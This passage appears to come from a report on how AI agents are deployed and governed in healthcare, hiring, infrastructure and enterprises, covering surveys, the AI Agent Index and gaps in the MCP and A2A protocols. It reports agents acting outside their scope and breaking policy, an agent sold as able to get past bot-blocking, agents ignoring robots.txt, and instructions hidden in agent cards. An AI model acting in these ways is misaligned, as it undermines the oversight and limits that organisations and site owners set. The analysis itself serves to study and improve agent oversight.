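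The strongest evidence on WISeR's effects is a study by Neprash and Barnett, published in *JAMA* in October 2026. According to *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), the study used electronic health records to compare the six WISeR states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Steroid injections fell by 7% in the WISeR states and rose by 14% elsewhere. The other targeted services fell by 22% in the WISeR states and by 4% elsewhere. Services that CMS had planned to include but never did showed no significant change, which suggests that the new prior authorization requirement caused the drop.

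The study does not show whether the patients who went without these procedures would have benefited from them. The effect also faded between the first quarter and the second. Because the study compares states with prior authorisation to states without it, it does not isolate AI's contribution. Human reviewers applying the same rules might have reduced the procedures just as much.

In June 2026, Representative DelBene's office (2026) published a letter from members of Congress asking CMS for each state's approvals, denials, dismissals, appeals and waiting times. Those numbers would show whether Texas was typical and how often patients win on appeal.

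WISeR was still running in November 2026. A Senate attempt to repeal it failed in July by 46 votes to 50. The temporary law that funds it expires on 11 December, and a House committee has approved a bill that would end its funding. Without a change in the law, the trial is due to run until the end of 2031. Hospitals can also use AI to prepare their requests, in which case software may handle both sides of the exchange.

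### Hiring: many tools, few decisions

Employers use AI to write job advertisements, find candidates, screen applications and hold interviews. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, for example, turns a job description into a list of qualifications, searches for people who match and drafts messages to them, while a recruiter decides whom to pursue.

*2025 Talent Trends*, a report by the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), an American professional association, found that 43% of organisations used AI for human-resources tasks, up from 26% a year earlier. About half of those (51%) used it for recruiting. Of those recruiting with AI, 66% used it to write job descriptions and 44% to screen CVs. Multiplying these shares gives about 22% of all organisations using AI for recruiting and about 10% using it to screen CVs, a task that could directly cost someone a job. CV screening includes simple scoring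 software, so the 10% does not measure the use of agents.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment with a recruitment company that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters then decided whom to hire, based on the interview and a standardised test.

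Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely than those in the human group to get a job offer, 18% more likely to start the job, and 17% more likely to start and stay at least 30 days. These are relative increases on low rates. Roughly 9.7% of applicants in the AI group got offers, compared with 8.7% in the human group, or about one extra offer per 100 interviews. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would do worse.

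The retention result covers all applicants, including those who never got an offer. The AI interviews raised the number of applicants who started a job by 18% and the number still employed after 30 days by 17%, so new hires from the two groups were about equally likely to stay that long.

Recruiters made the decisions, so the AI's effect must have come from how it conducted the interviews. Transcripts show that it drew out more information relevant to hiring. Recruiters scored the AI's interviews higher, but they also put more weight on the standardised test for those applicants, perhaps because they were less sure how to judge interviews they had not conducted.

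Given the choice, 78% of applicants chose the AI interviewer, and those with lower test scores were more likely to do so. Satisfaction was similar in the AI and human groups. About 5% of applicants ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI, and about 7% of the calls had technical problems.

Random assignment and a very large sample make this trial much better evidence of an effect than a survey or a vendor's case study. It applies most directly to high-volume recruitment for entry-level jobs, where interviews follow a set guide. It does not test what would happen if the AI also chose whom to hire, or if applicants used AI to answer the questions, which would make the interview another interaction between two AI systems.

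### Infrastructure: old automation and new agents

Infrastructure has relied on automatic control for decades. Protective relays disconnect a faulty power line within a fraction of a second, and control software adjusts generators every few seconds to keep supply and demand in balance. Controllers at water utilities start pumps when a tank runs low. Telecoms networks reroute traffic around broken links, and cloud platforms restart failed programs and add capacity when demand rises.

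The controllers act without anyone approving each action, so they have more freedom than nearly any agent in a hospital or bank. But each does only a narrow job, so they are not AI agents in the sense used here. A survey that asked utilities about "autonomous systems" would mostly measure how much of this older equipment they own.

Some of these controllers use machine learning. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), from DeepMind and Google, describes a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how possible changes to the cooling equipment would affect energy use, and the system picks the best option that meets its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checks the instruction again before carrying it out. An earlier version only recommended changes for human operators to make. The newer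 one directly controlled physical equipment years before companies began selling language-model agents, but it could only run the cooling.

TM Forum, a telecoms industry association, grades network automation from level 0 (fully manual) to level 5 (fully autonomous). A level 4 network largely runs itself, whereas an L4 agent on the scale in the first section stops for a person's approval. An operator that announces "level 4 autonomy" is describing its network, which may contain no language-model agents.

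One early use of language models in grid control rooms is reading outage reports. *California is set to become the first US state to manage power outages with AI* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2025) reported that the state's grid operator would test a generative AI product called Genie on these reports, which engineers had been searching by hand for details that affect the grid. Reading reports does not require permission to open or close a circuit, though a missed detail could still lead to a bad decision.

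Cloud operations offer clearer examples of language-model agents with permission to change a live system. Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in customers' cloud services. In review mode, it proposes a fix and waits for an engineer to approve it. In autonomous mode, it applies the fix itself, within the permissions the customer has given it. The agent can therefore run at L4 or L5, depending on one setting. Sales figures would not show how many customers have turned on autonomous mode.

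Cloud operators have practical reasons to adopt AI agents before other infrastructure operators do. Their systems already accept instructions as text and code, which language models handle well. Engineers can often test a change on a copy of the system and reverse it within minutes if it fails, though an agent that can make such changes can still cause an outage. A water utility cannot test changes on a duplicate pipe network or recall water that has already reached homes.

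### How much autonomy each sector grants

The deployments differ less in how capable the software is than in which step its owners let it complete alone.

| Deployment | What the software may do alone | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, first phase | Collect information and recommend a renewal | Every renewal |
| Doctronic, second phase | Send a renewal to a pharmacist | Escalated cases, plus a later check of 10% |
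| WISeR | Assist with reviews, but not issue a denial | Every denial |
| AI voice interviewer | Hold the whole interview | Every job offer |
| Azure SRE Agent, autonomous mode | Change a live cloud service | Which permissions the agent has |
| Grid and water controllers (not AI agents) | Operate equipment continuously | The rules and safety limits |

Of the three sectors, automated systems have the most autonomy in infrastructure, but most of that autonomy belongs to controllers that are not AI agents. Among the language-model agents in these examples, those in cloud operations have the widest authority. In healthcare, Utah has specified how a company can move from L4 to L5 and what evidence it needs, but the state's first pilot had not made that move after seven months. In hiring, the AI interviewer conducted each interview on its own but took no part in deciding the outcome.

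About 22% of organisations recruit with AI, while 71% of American hospitals have predictive AI, but the AI used in hiring can act with less human involvement. An AI interviewer talks to applicants with no recruiter on the call, whereas hospital staff decide what to do after seeing a risk score.

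## What organisations say about how they govern agents

Cross-industry surveys put the share of organisations with some form of AI governance anywhere from 6% to 98%. Both extremes come from the accounting and consulting firm EY. In September 2026, it published a survey of 202 senior decision-makers at American public companies worth over a billion dollars (EY, 2026). *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98% had a formal AI policy. In December, EY and Oxford Economics published a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, of whom only 6% reported monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

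Other surveys fall in between. In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), 21% of companies had a "mature model" for governing autonomous agents. Gartner (2025) found that 13% of IT leaders strongly agreed they had the right governance structures to manage agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 66% of respondents reported clear guardrails that define agents' boundaries. In a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne, 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI (Pogorelec, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 2026).

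| Survey | Who answered | Date | Result | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 360 IT application leaders at organisations with at least 250 staff | Answers from May and June 2025 | 13% strongly agreed they had the right structures | Gartner, which sells research and advice |
| Deloitte | 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries | Answers from August and September 2025 | 21% had a mature model | Deloitte, which sells consulting |
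| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals | Answers from January 2026 | 66% had clear guardrails | Token Security, which sells security for agents |
| EY | 202 decision-makers at large American companies | Published September 2026 | 98% had a formal AI policy | EY, which sells consulting and audits |
| Vanson Bourne | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Published November 2026 | 87% wanted better approval, monitoring and control | Probably Avanade, an IT consultancy whose chief executive comments on the results |
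| EY and Oxford Economics | 1,754 business and government leaders | Published December 2026 | 6% had full controls across most or all agents | EY |

### Why 13%, 21% and 66% are compatible

The surveys asked about different parts of governance, so their results can differ widely without contradicting one another. An organisation can have an AI policy without setting limits for each agent, and it can set limits without being able to enforce them.

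EY's 98% is the share of companies with any formal AI policy, even one that never mentions agents. In that survey, 91% of companies were piloting or deploying agents, and roughly half of those had not updated their governance to cover agents. So about 45% of the companies were running agents under rules written for other kinds of AI. Some of the 94% of British financial firms with firm-wide AI policies may be doing the same.

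The 66% figure from the Cloud Security Alliance's survey is for boundaries on agents, such as the insurer's $5,000 limit on its payment agent. In the same survey, 59% of respondents clearly documented their agents' purposes and 68% reviewed their agents' permissions.

Deloitte describes a mature model as including real-time monitoring, audit trails that record the full chain of an agent's actions, and rules on which decisions need human approval. If the insurer wrote down its $5,000 limit but checked the payment logs only once a month, it would count towards the 98% and the 66% but not the 21%.

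Two other surveys suggest that Deloitte's figure of 21% is plausible. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 66% of organisations had boundaries, but 59% monitored mainly at intervals, which leaves at most 41% with real-time monitoring. In a survey for the security company Cequence, about 54% could easily produce a complete record of an agent's actions over the past 30 days. If these three practices were unrelated, about 15% of organisations would have all of them (0.66 × 0.41 × 0.54). If every organisation with real-time monitoring also had the other two, the share would be 41%. Deloitte's figure lies between these estimates, but the samples differ too much for this to be more than a rough check.

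Gartner's 13% is lower partly because it leaves out everyone who only somewhat agreed. That group can be large. When Gartner asked whether agents would replace applications within two to four years, 12% strongly agreed and 34% somewhat agreed. IDM's *Governance Gaps Stall AI Agent Adoption* dropped the word "strongly" and reported that only 13% say they have appropriate structures. A reader would conclude that the other 87% think they lack them, which Gartner did not find.

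Deloitte's own presentation is also misleading. Under the heading "AI agents are scaling faster than the guardrails", its report compares the 74% of companies that expect to use agents at least moderately within two years with the 21% that have mature governance now. Only 23% were using agents at that level when Deloitte asked, and the rest used them minimally or not at all. The share of companies with mature governance was therefore almost the same as the share using agents at least moderately. Deloitte does not publish how far the two groups overlap, so mature governance may have been common or rare among the companies that used agents most. It also prints the questions behind its charts but not the one behind the 21%, so it is unclear whether respondents were given a definition of "mature".

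Estimates of how many organisations govern their agents also depend on whether governance has to be central to count. OutSystems, a software company, surveyed 1,879 IT leaders. Elmerdata's *Governance Arrived Too Late for Agentic AI* reports that 36% governed agents centrally and 41% relied on rules for each project. Almost two thirds therefore lacked central governance, although about 77% had rules of some kind.

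### When an agent exceeds its limits

The survey for Token Security comes closest to measuring escalation. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of respondents require a human to approve the action, 24% require a log entry and 11% block it automatically (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The Alliance's announcement does not account for the other 27%.

Suppose the insurer's payment agent tries to send $8,000. An approval rule, if it works, stops the payment at least until a manager decides, while a logging rule lets it go through. The announcement says that "only" 11% block such actions, but about 49% either block them or require approval. The 24% that require a log entry depend on somebody reading the log in time, which is doubtful where monitoring is periodic.

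Some of the 38% may have an approval rule but lack the software to carry it out. In the OutSystems survey, 66% found it technically difficult to build checkpoints that pause an agent for a human decision. elmerdata reports that most settled for having people watch the agents run.

Organisations seem better prepared to review the actions they expect from agents than to handle unexpected ones. In the survey for Token Security, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier actions, and another 24% kept a human involved in most tasks. The combined 77% is about twice the share that require approval for an out-of-scope action. For example, an insurer may require a signature on every large payment but have no procedure for a payment agent that starts editing claim records.

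Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence, which sells protection for applications and agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that only 32% said they could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means. Another 55% said they needed hours and manual work.

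All these percentages are shares of the full 202. The 65% in the headline combines the 29% (about 59 organisations) that suffered measurable harm with the 36% (about 72) that caught a near-miss. Mascellino gives the near-misses as a share of all respondents, and the two groups add up to 65% only if the harm figure is too. Several outlets wrongly gave the 29% as a share of the 65%, including IT Brew in *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* and Compare the Cloud in *Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Are Scoped Correctly. Two-Thirds Haven't Actually Checked*. On that reading, only about 38 organisations suffered harm, and more than a third of those affected had neither harm nor a near-miss.

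The 32% includes organisations that have never had to contain anything, and the sample includes some that were only evaluating agents. The figure therefore measures confidence in a mechanism more than how the mechanism has performed. Elsewhere in the survey, confidence was a poor guide to practice. Of the respondents, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the minimum access for the task, and 34% checked whether an agent was authorised at the moment it acted. Christopher Steffen, who wrote the report, said most organisations had policies and trusted them, but there was a gap between what was written down and what was enforced.

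Banks report similar weaknesses in stopping AI. FT Longitude, the *Financial Times*' research arm, surveyed 300 banking executives for the software companies SAS and Microsoft. *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) reports that 42% of the banks lacked a "kill switch" to shut down a misbehaving model, and 18% had operational AI governance. These questions covered AI models in general, including older ones that only score risks.

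### What counts as an incident

Two of these surveys report a figure of 65%, but for different things. In the survey for Cequence, it refers to agents acting outside their intended scope, and more than half of those cases were near-misses. In the survey for Token Security, it is the share of organisations that had an agent-related incident in the past year, and no respondent said there was no material business impact.

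Other surveys used different definitions. A Harris Poll survey for Dataiku, an AI software company, asked 685 chief information officers in eight countries whether an agent had broken company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports that 31% had seen this. In an earlier survey for Zenity, which also sells agent governance software, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, reported confirmed or suspected incidents at 88% of companies, according to nocode.tech's *88% of Companies Have Already Seen AI Agent Security Failures*. The highest figure is in EY's *拥有互联AI智能体控制机制的组织更有可能报告更大的成本节约*, the Chinese version of its December announcement.

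| Survey | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harris Poll for Dataiku | An agent broke policy and affected the business or customers | 31% |
| EY, September 2026 | An AI incident with material negative effects | 36% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | An agent-related incident | 65% |
| Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence | An out-of-scope action, including near-misses | 65% |
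| Gravitee | A confirmed or suspected security incident | 88% |
| EY, December 2026 | Any agent problem or near-miss that needed intervention | 99% |

Wider definitions generally produce higher shares, so the spread is little evidence of how agents' behaviour differs between samples. Press reports quoting 99% and 31% could describe the same companies.

The number of reported breaches also depends on detection, because an organisation can report a breach of policy only if it has a policy and notices the breach. In the Harris Poll, 53% of British respondents had seen a breach, compared with 31% of respondents overall. The News International presents this as a problem with British governance, but British companies may be watching their agents more closely.

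The same difficulty affects a widely quoted result from the survey for Token Security. The announcement's headline states that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments", but respondents reported only that they had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year. Some of them may have registered the agents they found and have no unknown ones left, and the other 18% would include any company that never looked. The announcement also treats the 82% as contradicting the 68% who were confident in their view of their agents. At least half of the respondents must have given both answers, and some of them may have been confident because they had looked.

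### Who paid and who answered

Most of the sponsors sell products or services that address the problem their survey found. Token Security, which sells software that discovers agents and controls their access, helped write the questionnaire. Zenity also helped write the one for its survey, according to Claw Times. OutSystems, which sells a unified platform for agents, found that 96% of IT leaders considered such a platform important but only 7% had one. In the September survey by EY, which sells assurance, 92% of companies that put AI deployments through formal assurance reviews found problems.

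Every sponsor here benefits commercially from a wide gap between adoption and control, and a sponsor can influence which questions a survey includes and which result becomes the headline. That does not make the figures false, and the Cloud Security Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers in both of its surveys.

Some survey questions also make it almost certain that the results will show a gap in governance. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 87% of respondents agreed that their company needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, which few managers would deny. The same share said AI projects needed faster authorisation, so for some of them "better" may mean quicker approval rather than stronger controls. The survey also covered predictive models and older process automation, so it is weak evidence about agents in particular.

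Self-reporting probably biases the results in the other direction. Senior people may not know what happens at lower levels of their organisation, and they have reason to describe it as well run. That incentive makes their admissions more believable. In EY's September survey, 47% acknowledged bypassing governance at some point to meet a deadline. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) for Strata Identity, 84% doubted they could pass a compliance audit of their agents' behaviour or access.

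The samples leave out many organisations too. Deloitte included only companies that already used AI every day. The survey for Cequence covered companies with at least 1,000 employees, and Vanson Bourne's covered companies with revenue above $500 million. A small clinic or recruitment agency that buys a ready-made agent would appear in none of them. Vanson Bourne found that 90% of companies with revenue below $5 billion wanted better controls, compared with 70% of larger ones, so governance may be weaker still among the small organisations these surveys excluded. Like the finance surveys, these samples are also probably biased towards companies engaged with AI.

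Results that run against a sponsor's interest deserve more weight. Token Security had little to gain from the finding that 66% had defined guardrails. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* notes that 68% in the survey for Cequence had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment. The survey report presents this as governance arriving late, but it is also evidence that the reviews were more than a formality.

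### Companies that hold their agents back

Weak governance matters less where agents have little freedom, and many companies restrict them. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports a survey of 500 enterprises worldwide by Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. In Gartner's survey, 75% had deployed or were working on some kind of agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones. Fully autonomous operation was also rare in the survey for Token Security, at 13%.

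Some companies may have become more cautious during 2026. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked organisations with autonomous agents whether they let automated checks alone approve some changes to live systems, or were preparing to within a year. The share that said yes to either fell from 75% in July to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). Companies rarely change their engineering plans that fast, so part of the fall may come from a change in who answered.

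Other results suggest that agents have more freedom. In EY's December survey, 41% of respondents let agents make or approve material business decisions. More than half of Vanson Bourne's respondents said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. These findings are compatible with the one from Infosys and HfS, because an agent can do a simple task, such as approving standard refunds, and still make the decision alone.

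Restricting an agent is one way of governing it. A hospital whose agent can read appointment lists but not change them might truthfully report that it has no mature governance model, even though the agent can do little damage. Infosys and HfS attribute companies' caution partly to a lack of governance and accountability. If they are right, the companies that report immature governance are often the same ones that restrict their agents.

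These restrictions usually apply to one agent at a time. Each of the insurer's three claims agents does a narrow task, but together they paid for a roof that the policy did not cover.

### The missing questions about interactions

The surveys are evidence that many organisations govern agents weakly in general, but none of the results above from Deloitte, Gartner, EY, Vanson Bourne or the Cloud Security Alliance concerns rules for what passes between agents. Deloitte says agents can coordinate work with other agents, yet none of the questions printed in its report covers how companies control this.

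Gravitee's survey comes closest. According to nocode.tech, it found that only 24% of organisations had full visibility into communication between agents. The figure is useful, but Gravitee (2026) advertises a platform that lets companies "secure, manage, and observe" these interactions. Visibility also differs from governance, since a company could record every message its agents exchange without deciding which ones an agent should obey, or set strict rules without being able to check whether its agents follow them.

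Salt Security found that 48.9% of organisations had no visibility into traffic between machines, which includes traffic from ordinary software as well as agents, according to Claw Times. In the survey for Cequence, 14% of organisations let agents connect to external tools through MCP without restriction, Compare the Cloud reports. Most of the others kept a list of approved connections, though fewer than half of those regularly audited it. Such a list controls which tools an agent can reach, but does not necessarily cover whose instructions the agent may follow.

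Some companies do have rules for other people's agents. JPMorgan restricts outside agents' access to its systems because of security concerns, Noto reports. This is a form of interaction governance, but a survey limited to questions about policies, guardrails and monitoring would not have recorded it. Conversely, a company could look well governed in most of these surveys without having any rules about what its agents pass to one another.

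## What developers' documents and communication protocols leave out

Researchers can study governance by reading documents, without relying on managers' accounts of their own companies. The AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, records what developers had disclosed about 30 agents. A paper from June examines whether the protocols that connect agents can express rules for their interactions. Anyone can check these audits against the same documents, but neither can cover rules that a company keeps private.

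### How the Agent Index worked

Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then screened them. A product had to be agentic enough, publicly available, usable without programming, and general-purpose. It also had to be prominent, and either heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion was enough to meet that requirement. The 30 that qualified were 12 chat products, five agents that operate a web browser, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

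Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each product, and a second person reviewed every entry. The fields cover the product, the company, the technical design, autonomy and control, dealings with other systems, and safety. The authors did not test the agents. They gave developers four weeks to correct the draft entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps covered 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with about 8% of the rest. Some of this difference arises because the other entries include the product's name and price, which any seller publishes.

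| Type of product | Products | Usual autonomy | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | L1 to L3 | 44% |
| Browser | 5 | L4 to L5 | 60% |
| Business platform | 13 | L1 to L2 during design, L3 to L5 once deployed | 66% |

Developers disclose less about the more autonomous types of agent, but this may reflect which companies make them. The AI Agent Index lists seven chat products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, companies that publish more about safety than most developers. The figure for business platforms matters most for interactions between agents, because only products of this type support A2A.

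Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 agents are at the highest levels of autonomy, so at least nine of those had no published evaluation of this kind. Tests of the underlying model are a poor substitute, since an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

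Even a filled entry can contain little about the agent. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, but four of those entries point to the safety report for the model Claude Opus 4.5. The index records only whether information exists, so readers have to judge its quality themselves.

Nearly all the agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Two companies that have never dealt with each other may therefore have agents with the same weaknesses. This concentration lets evaluators focus on a few models, though they would still have to test each agent built on them.

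### Approval, stopping and disclosure

Products differ in when they prompt users for approval. Three coding tools do so before sensitive steps such as editing files or running commands, while four browser agents do so only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default when a business creates an agent, but agents that start automatically can run without it. Users of Perplexity's Comet browser cannot easily step in once a task has started.

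Twenty products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four others that can act autonomously have none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. An insurer using such a platform might have to halt all its claims processing to stop one faulty triage agent.

Products also differ in how much they show of what an agent does. Ten products show a detailed trace of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six show summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool use. For many business platforms, public documents do not make clear whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

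For 21 of the products, no documented practice was found of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI. Business platforms generally leave this to the company that deploys the agent. The insurer would therefore have to decide whether its agent says it is an AI when it emails a builder.

Websites have similar trouble recognising agents. Software that visits a site normally sends a short text naming itself. Seven products publish stable names and network addresses that a site can check, but six send text resembling that of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify their origin. The insurer's website could therefore recognise one customer's ChatGPT Agent but mistake a different agent for the customer using it.

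Developers also disagree about which rules agents should follow on other people's websites. Many sites have a file called robots.txt that lists what automated visitors may read. The developers of six of the products say their crawlers obey the file, while 16 products have no clear statement about how they behave on the web. Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past systems that block bots.

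Perplexity argues that an agent fetching a page for a user works like a human assistant, so the restrictions in robots.txt should not apply. This is somewhat persuasive, because robots.txt was designed for crawlers that collect pages in bulk. But if agents are allowed to ignore the file and sites cannot reliably recognise them, site owners can do little to set terms for their visits.

The index has four fields on dealings with other systems: disclosure to people, technical identification, supported standards and web conduct. None covers whose instructions an agent accepts or how it limits the authority it passes on. The index shows that developers often leave out basic facts that interaction rules would depend on, but it does not record whether they publish the rules themselves.

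### What the index could not cover

The index excluded products built for a single field, such as legal analysis, so it provides little information about specialised clinical, trading or recruiting agents, whose documentation could be better or worse. Utah, for example, has published more about Doctronic's limits and results than many developers in the index have about their products.

The index describes public documents as of 31 December 2025, so it misses anything published since, along with products such as OpenClaw. Its authors read only documents in English and Mandarin. "None found" can also mean that a developer ran safety tests but never published them, or shared them only with customers under contract.

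### An audit of agent protocols

Protocols might still supply rules for interactions if developers do not publish them. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) checked five protocols against six requirements drawn from theories of collective decision-making, research on multi-agent systems, and standards for corporate governance. The five include MCP, A2A and ACP, an IBM protocol for structured messages between agents.

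| Requirement | What the protocol must define | MCP | A2A | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | How agents join, leave and receive roles | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Deliberation | How agents take turns to argue and challenge | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Voting | How agents vote, with a quorum and rounds | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Preserved dissent | How the decision keeps minority views | Absent | Absent | Absent |
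| Human escalation | When and how a decision goes to a person | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log that allows a full reconstruction | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| **Score out of 12** | | **1** | **1** | **2** |

A protocol earned two points for fully meeting a requirement and one for partly meeting it. No protocol fully met any requirement. A2A earned one point for Agent Cards, public files in which agents describe what they do and how to reach them. ACP earned one point for the roles agents take in a conversation and another for its negotiation messages, such as "propose" and "counter". MCP earned one point for tracking sessions and returning structured results from tools. ANP scored zero and ERC-8004 scored two.

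The requirements suit a committee of agents better than a chain of them. In the paper's example, five agents decide whether a system design meets compliance rules. They admit a reviewer, challenge a claim, cast sealed votes, record a dissent and refer the matter to a vice-president if average confidence falls below 0.6. The insurer's claims agents, which have no reason to vote, need a way to check who authorised a payment and up to what sum. None of the six requirements covers this, so a protocol could score 12 and still have no way to express a $5,000 limit.

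The score for escalation also looks too harsh. Under A2A, an agent can stop mid-task and ask for authorisation. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from the open-source agent infrastructure project AGNTCY, gives the example of an agent that needs approval to restart a live payments service. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) dates version 1.0 to March 2026, three months before the audit. MCP also lets a tool ask the user for input, but Kang and Diponegoro did not count this because it does not specify when a decision must go to a person. Their definition of "partial" covers a protocol that meets only some of a requirement, and both mechanisms seem to fit it. Counting them would raise MCP and A2A to two points each, which is still very low.

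ACP's score matters less than it seems to because, according to Ghumare, ACP merged into A2A in August 2025, ten months before the audit scored them separately.

### Tracing one message

Suppose the insurer's assessment agent uses A2A to tell the payment agent to pay $4,000 for the storm-damaged roof. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference, lists the fields the message can have.

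| What the payment agent needs to know | Where the message carries it |
|---|---|
| What to do | The content, as text, a file or structured data |
| Which task and conversation this belongs to | Two optional identifiers |
| Which earlier tasks it relates to | An optional list of identifiers |
| Who sent it | A "role" field, which only separates the calling side from the answering side |
| When it was sent | No field |
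| Who authorised the payment | No field |
| The maximum sum, and when the authority expires | No field |
| How anyone checked the date of damage | No field |

The role field has the same value, "user", for every caller, so a message from the triage agent would have the same role as one from a claims manager's own software. The payment agent could tell them apart by the login credential sent with the request, but not if the insurer's agents share one login. A credential can also carry "scopes", labels for what its holder may do, but A2A leaves their meaning to each developer.

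The assessment agent has better information about the payment agent because it can read that agent's card, which names the provider, lists the agent's skills and may carry a digital signature. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the owner of the signing key signed it. As Ghumare points out, an agent reading the card must still decide whether to trust that owner. An attacker can also hide instructions in the card's text for the model that reads it.

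Every message also has a free-form field called metadata. The assessment agent could use it to write that a manager approved up to $5,000, but A2A doesn't define what that note means, so the payment agent may ignore it. The triage agent could write the same note even if no manager had approved anything. A2A would also deliver the mistaken date, 9 July, as reliably as a correct one.

If a task is in doubt, the payment agent can pause it and explain what approval it needs. When the agent that called it is working for another agent, the request can pass up the chain in the same way. Pausing grants no permission, and approval for one step does not automatically cover later messages. But the calling agent may answer the request itself, so the insurer needs its own rule that such requests must reach a person.

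The payment agent might send the money using a banking tool through MCP. The call specifies the tool and its inputs, such as the account and amount, and normally includes the name and version of the calling software. The tool can request confirmation before it acts. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, the confirmation request is "Delete 3 files?" and the reply is yes or no, with no name.

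### Whether another layer can supply the rules

Kang and Diponegoro argue that MCP and A2A can carry a vote or an approval as ordinary content but cannot interpret, validate or enforce it. One defence of the protocols is that they need only carry messages, and companies can add governance in separate software, just as they approve purchases by email every day even though email has no field for a manager's spending limit. Kang and Diponegoro accept that governance can work without support from the protocol, but object that each application then has to build the same functions again.

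The defence is convincing within one organisation. The insurer controls both agents, so it can define a metadata entry for the payment limit and program the payment agent to reject any message without a valid one. Developers already build on the protocols in this way. The *Advanced* documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, shows how to pass a remote agent's question to a person and send back the answer.

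The separate layer works between organisations only if they all use the same one. A2A allows for this through extensions, which are published additions to the protocol. An agent's card can mark an extension as required, and callers must then understand it and comply. The insurer and its builders could agree on an extension for spending limits. But if another insurer chose a different extension, a builder working for both would have to support two formats.

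The defence mostly fails in an open environment, where a customer's agent may not support the insurer's extension. The insurer could reject the agent or accept it without the information, but could not make it supply a trustworthy mandate.

Adding standard fields to the protocols would solve only part of this problem. A field for "authorised by" would let unrelated agents read the same claim, but a dishonest or mistaken agent could still fill it in wrongly. The recipient would also need proof from the person or organisation named, and software that refuses to act without it. AGNTCY notes that A2A's guidance on extensions likewise tells developers to treat extension data from outsiders as untrusted.

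### What newer versions have changed

Kang and Diponegoro expected the gap to narrow significantly within six to 12 months. A new version of MCP was released on 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nothing on membership, deliberation, voting or dissent. Tools can still prompt for confirmation, though by a different technical route. The Model Context Protocol project now allows these prompts only while a tool is handling a request, so each one traces back to something a user or agent started.

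The changes to record-keeping are mixed. The new version drops the sessions that contributed to MCP's only point, and its developers plan to remove the logging feature in favour of outside tools. It also standardises the labels that let a company follow one request through several systems. These labels would help the insurer trace a payment, but they do not show who authorised it or make the record tamper-evident. Ghumare adds that when a request passes through both A2A and MCP, each part still needs its own tracing.

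MCP's July extension for long-running tasks may have created a new weakness. The security company Mindgard reports in *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* that the extension does not require servers to check who is asking about a task. An earlier draft included that requirement. By contrast, agents following A2A's security rules limit each caller to the tasks it has permission to see.

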